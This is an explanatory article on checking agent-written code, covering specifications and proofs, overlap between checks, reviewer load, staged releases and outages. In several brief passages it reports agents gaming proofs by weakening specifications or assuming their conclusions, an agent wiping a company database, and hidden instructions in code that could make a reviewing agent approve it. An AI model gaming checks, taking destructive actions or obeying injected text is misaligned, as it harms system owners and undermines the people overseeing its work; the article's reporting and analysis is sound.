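| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three verification systems. A correct specification helped a lot, but one that the model wrote itself did not. When the model wrote specifications separately, only 56% of them passed an audit by language models. The most common fault, as with the shop's refund page, was that the specification described some functions correctly but left out others that the fix also needed.

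The English specification helped at least as much as the formal ones, so most of the gain seems to come from knowing the required behaviour rather than from the proof. The system used to prepare the correct specifications also had access to the human fix and the hidden tests, which a team would not have.

Ma and colleagues argue that the proofs still matter. Of the 97.8% of tasks resolved with the English specification, only 80.0% also passed a search for differences from the human fix. With formal specifications, requiring a proof lowered the average by only 0.9 percentage points. But this comparison doesn't show how many differences the verified patches had, because the proofs covered only what was in the specification, while the search could find any difference from the human fix.

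The proofs also cover a version of the code written in another language, rather than the Python that runs, and they assume that the existing functions it calls behave as described. Random testing and language models check that the two versions agree and that the assumptions hold, which provides useful evidence but not proof.

Larger programs are harder. Vero has 43 projects with 2,705 specifications, and the agent has to write both the code and the proofs. The strongest agent fully solved 27 projects, and 10 remained unsolved by any agent. The agents could also prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

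Agents can game proofs as well as tests. An agent can weaken the specification or assume what it is supposed to prove, so the system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares the submitted specification with the original and rejects unproved assumptions.

Reading specifications takes time too. Those in SWE-Proof have about 117 lines per task, while the human fixes change about 14. For now, proofs make most sense for small pieces of code with clear rules and expensive failures, such as calculating a price. They help little when a change only moves or renames code. Of the 266 larger tasks from SWE-bench Pro that Ma and colleagues tried, 22 had no change in behaviour that their specifications could express, mostly for that reason.

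### How much several checks catch together

Suppose one check misses 20% of faults and another misses 30%. Of 100 faults, the first check lets 20 through, and the result depends on how the second check does on those 20:

| Second check's performance on the 20 | Faults it catches | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same as on other faults | 14 | 6 |
| It misses them all | 0 | 20 |
| It catches them all | 20 | 0 |

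```
missed by both = share missed by the first check
                 × share of those that the second also misses
```

If the two checks miss errors independently, 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of wrong changes pass both. If they tend to miss the same errors, up to 20% can pass, and at that limit the second check adds nothing. With 30% of attempts right, as in the earlier examples, 88% of accepted changes are right when 6% of wrong changes pass, and 68% when 20% do.

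False alarms add up as well. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct changes, two independent checks reject nearly 10%.

Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, measured how much two such checks overlap. The same model wrote property-based tests for 25 applications that agents had built. In one set of runs it started from the written requirements and looked at the code afterwards, and in the other it saw only the code. The two methods found 169 different bugs:

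| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 70 |
| Only the method that started from the requirements | 56 |
| Only the method that used the code alone | 43 |

If the misses were independent, the number of bugs that both methods missed would be about 56 × 43 / 70, or 34. Each method alone would then have missed around 40% of the bugs, and the two together about 17%. The number that both missed is probably higher, because some bugs are hard to find by any method. These numbers are approximate, because a language model classified the failures as bugs or not, and people checked only 25 of them.

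Tests based on the requirements were better at finding wrong calculations and steps in the wrong order, while tests based on the code found more failures on malformed or extreme inputs. The two methods overlapped much more in an experiment on PBT-Bench's planted faults, when both could read the same documentation. Together they found 342 faults, 288 of which both methods found.

Naziri and colleagues found even less overlap between different kinds of tool. On two compilers, two specialized fuzzers caused 23 and 4 crashes and the agent's property-based tests caused 4, with none in common. Using different models can also help. In PBT-Bench, eight models, each run with two prompts, together found 99.5% of the faults, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single pairing of model and prompt.

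For the shop, three checks with different sources of information would complement each other well:

| Fault | Type checker | Comparison with the old version | The shop's rule for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 100 loses its discount | misses it | catches it if it tries 100 | misses it |
| A member's order of 200 costs 170 | misses it | misses it | catches it |
| A rarely used refund option calls a function that doesn't exist | catches it | catches it only if it uses that option | misses it |

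Tests and a formal specification are a much weaker check on an agent's code if all three come from the same reading of the request. Adding a reviewing model may not help much either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reviewers did little better than chance on mistakes that had already passed their author's checks.

A team can measure how often two checks miss the same faults by collecting faults that once reached its users, running both checks on each, and counting how many neither catches. Planted faults are easier to collect, but small edits such as replacing `>=` with `>` are weak evidence of how well the checks catch faults caused by a misread request.

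## Review, release and the record in production

A reviewer can catch the shop's regression by noticing that `>=` has become `>`, even if no test covers the value 100. A reviewer who knows the shop may also ask what "a further 5% off" means, whereas the agent's own tests never check its interpretation of that phrase. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed every test.

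*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists three purposes of code review besides finding faults: keeping a consistent style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. It also cites older research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly suggested small improvements and asked about intent, and seldom found deep faults in the logic.

Agents seem to be leading reviewers to focus more on intent. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the 322 who compared their reviews with those before AI, 71% said they now concentrate more on matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. This checking takes time, and agents have greatly increased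 the number of changes to read.

### A firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

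The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times the earlier level.

Reviewing did not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The mix of reviews changed as well:

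| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with human comments also rose, from 39 to roughly 65, but only because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

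A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the count doesn't measure carelessness. But reviewers with twice the load probably don't read each change as closely as before. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of developers said they now fall short of their desired thoroughness more often than before AI, and 19% said they do so less often.

The company didn't make careful review faster either. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first edit to merge in 2026, up from 63 hours before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes merged without such a comment.

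### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect that share to rise if thinner review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. These authors opened more bug fixes over the following week, but also more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they were probably just busier.

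There are several ways for quality to fall without moving these figures:

- **Nobody notices the fault.** The shop won't revert the members' discount until someone complains about the price of an order of exactly 100.
- **The team repairs the fault instead of reverting it.** At the April 2026 level of AI use, the researchers estimate that developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.
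- **Reverts come late.** Suppose a team reverts 2% of its changes, each two months after merging it, and its output doubles in those two months. The reverts then make up only 1% of the current month's changes. The true rate could double, and the measured share would stay at 2%.
- **The measure doesn't show whose code failed.** The figures for individual developers count the reverts that each one wrote, which may undo a colleague's work.

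The follow-up check covered only one or two weeks, while the median defect in Foresight-SWE lasted 88 days. The researchers claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and the data support that. The records would look much the same if quality were declining slowly or if rare but expensive failures were becoming more common.

The company is also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new repositories. In its repositories from before 2022, adopting AI had no statistically significant effect on output.

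### How much agent-written code people review elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) has the broadest recent data. It covers pull requests merged up to June 2026 in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a minority of prolific contributors seems to cause it.

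Some accounts merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, generally with automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024. Part of the fall reflects a change in which projects were active. Among projects active throughout, the typical share reviewed was 40%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. This suggests that reviewers were reading the code less closely, but doesn't prove it. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024, and a reviewer who leaves two comments on every pull request will have a lower rate per line if the pull requests get longer.

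*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. More than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual figure for human-written pull requests. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, however, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' changes have a higher rate of human review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and a lower rate otherwise.

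*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers an earlier set of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular projects, which had far less human involvement. Of these, 12,975 had a recorded review, and other agents were the only reviewers on 7,625 of those. People left a recorded review on 5,350, or 16% of the total, though maintainers can read a change without recording a review.

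### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Some organisations have already set opposing rules on human code review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, which maintains a Linux operating system, and from the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

Monperrus argues in a position paper, with no new data, that agents should replace human code reviewers. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests at any hour, then fix the problems it finds. Monperrus argues that requiring people to approve agents' code creates a queue that grows with the agents' output, and that tired reviewers end up approving whatever looks right and passes its tests. Monperrus would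 keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment, which gives some support to the argument about tired reviewers. But weak review by people is a reason to drop human review only if agents catch what people would have caught.

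In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent reviewing code could find known bugs. They collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. A human reviewer had found the bug before the merge in half of them, and someone had reported it after the merge in the rest. The agent reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if one of its five most serious findings described the known one.

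| | Bugs found by people before the merge | Bugs found after the merge | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The researchers' choice of bugs determined the human row, so the 22-point gap doesn't show that the agent is better than people. The first two columns are more informative. The agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, which is a strong argument for adding it to human review. It also missed a fifth of the bugs that reviewers had caught, so a team that replaced its reviewers with the agent would have merged those bugs.

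Agents' best score on the benchmark rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, and newer models have come out since. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3. But the benchmark includes only bugs that someone has already noticed, and it doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 may have produced several per review.

The results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 similar tasks from a large company's private code. The bug was visible in the changed lines alone in only 23% of those tasks, compared with 46% of the open-source ones, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes in training. Agents also did worse on large changes and on bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suspect that an agent reviewing a fix concentrates on whether the fix works and neglects what it might break. Agents were better than human reviewers at catching severe bugs but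 worse at catching code that would be hard to maintain.

Most of these bugs were probably in code that people wrote. Agents did little better than guessing on the agent-made mistakes in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, though these were unusually hard to spot. Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kind of fault it tends to produce, and suggests having several different agents agree before a merge. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using several agents improved detection by only 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. A prompt that encouraged the agent to explore improved detection by 5.8% and cost 10% more. Monperrus also concedes that instructions hidden in submitted code could lead a reviewing agent to approve it, and that no one has fully solved this problem.

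AI review doesn't seem to relieve human reviewers much. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of developers who used it thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who did not, and slightly harder on average, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

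This evidence doesn't yet justify replacing human review everywhere. A team with limited time would do better to have AI review every change and reserve human review for changes that are large, affect distant code or depend on knowledge outside the codebase. The shop's developers could leave a new page layout to the agents and read every change to `price` themselves.

### Releasing a change in stages

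Some faults will get past every review, so many teams limit the damage a new version can do. In a staged release, the team sends a small share of traffic to the new version, perhaps 1%, and compares its errors and speed with those of the old one. If nothing looks wrong, the team raises the share step by step to 100%; otherwise, it rolls back by returning all traffic to the old version.

A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release:

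```
def price(total, member=False):
    if flag_is_on("members_discount"):
        return new_price(total, member)
    return old_price(total)
```

Once someone complains about an order of 100, the shop can switch the flag off and charge the old prices within seconds. But switching off a flag disables only the code behind it. If the agent had put just the extra 5% behind the flag and rewritten the rest of `price`, switching it off would end the members' discount but leave `> 100` in place.

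How long should a stage last? If a fault strikes each request independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

Suppose the fault strikes one request in 10,000. After 1,000 requests, the chance of having seen it is under 10%. After 10,000 it is only 63%, and it takes about 30,000 requests to reach 95%. (In general, about 3/*p* requests give a 95% chance.) For a service with 100,000 requests a day, that means:

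| Share of traffic on the new version | Requests a day | Time to reach 30,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3 days |
| 100% | 100,000 | 7 hours |

Few teams would hold a release at 1% for a month, so a fault this rare will usually reach everyone. A staged release is much better at limiting common faults. If the new version fails on every request and the team takes an hour to react, about 42 requests fail at the 1% stage, compared with about 4,200 in a full release.

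The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that someone recognizes the first failure. If the old version already fails on one request in 1,000 for other reasons, it would produce about 30 failures in 30,000 requests and the new version about 33, a difference well within ordinary chance. The extra failures would reach twice the usual random variation only after about 400,000 requests. The shop's regression produces no errors, because charging 100 instead of 90 looks like a normal sale. To notice it, the shop would have to compare the two versions' prices for the same orders.

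### What staging cannot catch

A fault that occurs only under unusual conditions may not appear at any stage, even after many requests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to its coding agent, released on 26 March 2026, that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the change kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. It had passed human and automated review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated experiment hid the fault in most sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company has since promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. Anthropic doesn't say whether an agent wrote the faulty change.

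Load is another condition that small trials rarely reproduce. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes Microsoft's account of one such failure. In July, Microsoft shipped a fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365 with a bug that froze them under a certain type of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred in November and the bug took down Outlook and Teams.

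Load can also grow faster than the system does. Willison describes an example from OpenAI's December 2024 outage in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Every machine in a cluster began making requests that took more work to process the larger the cluster was. With ten times as many machines, each making requests that take ten times as much work, the total load is 100 times as high, so a trial on a small cluster would have looked fine.

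Releasing code gradually does little good if the data that triggers a fault goes everywhere at once. Willison records that in Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, the faulty code had no feature flag or proper error handling, and the bad data spread around the world within seconds.

Rolling back the code doesn't restore data that the new version has changed. Suppose an agent's change drops the decimals from the price in every saved order. Rolling back restores the old `price` function, but the decimals are lost unless the shop has a backup, and a backup lacks the orders placed since it was made. Refunds that the shop has already paid are harder to recover. The usual precaution is to write the new data alongside the old and delete the old only after the new version has run for some time. An agent that deletes the old data as unused in the same change removes that protection.

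### Outages that agent-written code caused

Public reports that clearly blame an agent's code change for an outage are scarce, and the best ones come from small companies. In August 2025, Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, drew attention to a case at sketch.dev. A model had moved some code from one file to another during a refactoring and changed one word. A simplified version is:

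```
while True:
    result = read_next()
    if result.failed:
        log("could not read")
        break        # became: continue
```

When the code was moved, a `break` became a `continue`. The program then retried after a read error instead of leaving the loop, so a single persistent error made it loop forever and brought the system down. Reviewers can easily miss such a change because diffs typically show moved code as a block of deleted lines in one file and a block of new lines in another. A test that made the read fail would have caught it.

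Christopher Meiklejohn has reported two failures of Zabriskie, a social app written entirely by coding agents. In one, described in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026), every page went blank one evening in April, and he had to undo three releases by hand. An automatic check meant to slow the agents down had approved the faulty changes because their paperwork was complete, then blocked the rollback. A rollback needs its own route past such checks, and a team should rehearse it before an emergency.

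The second failure came in August, when the app broke down in front of its largest crowd, though its health checks still reported no problem. Agents had written the code and the tests, and other agents had reviewed each change. Meiklejohn writes in *Local Reasoning* that nothing in that process was responsible for checking the combined load of the changes.

Both companies' accounts are credible because each company is describing its own mistakes. But two companies are a tiny sample, and Zabriskie is an extreme case because its only human developer never reads the code. The 19 regressions in Bun's port to Rust should be counted with these failures, although they caused no reported outage. So should a case from Newman and colleagues' interviews, in which an AI-written fix solved one problem but broke the usual way of viewing mail, and the team noticed only after merging it.

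The evidence from large companies is more disputed. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that lasted six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a trend of incidents connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information, not because of faulty AI-written code. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the full incident reports.

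### Outages with other causes

Agents have also done damage by running commands on live systems. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Amazon's Kiro agent caused outages of a cost-tracking service after engineers let it make changes with little oversight. Restricted permissions and backups that the agent can't reach protect against deletions like the one in April, which better tests of the code would not have prevented.

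Many outages blamed on AI have nothing to do with agent-written code. The large Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025 came from a timing fault in software that automatically manages network addresses (Hall 2026, *AI code quality*). People also suspected AI in a series of failures in November 2026, but Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved in its outage. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* gives a newly installed router as the leading explanation for the failure that grounded flights across the United States.

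AI may have played an indirect part in some of the others. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) report that organisations hurried to repair security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the repairs caused outages. These regressions are a good reason to release even urgent repairs in stages, but they don't show that agents wrote the faulty repairs.

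### Surveys and the missing denominator

Survey results are much more alarming. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them outages. Such answers are opinions about causes, and few respondents are likely to have traced each outage to particular lines of code and checked whether AI wrote them. Companies that sell testing and monitoring tools also pay for many of these surveys, and they benefit from worrying results.

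Even if every answer were accurate, the figure would be a poor measure of risk. Suppose AI writes half of an organisation's changes, and these are exactly as safe as the changes people write. If three outages are each caused by a faulty change, the chance that AI wrote at least one of those changes is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. With two outages it is 75%. So one would expect a figure of about four in five even if AI code were no more dangerous than any other.

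To measure the risk, a company would have to label agent-written changes, trace each incident to the change that caused it, and compare incidents per thousand agent-written changes with the rate for other changes of similar size and importance. The company in He and colleagues' study already labels its AI-written pull requests, but the researchers did not have its incident records.
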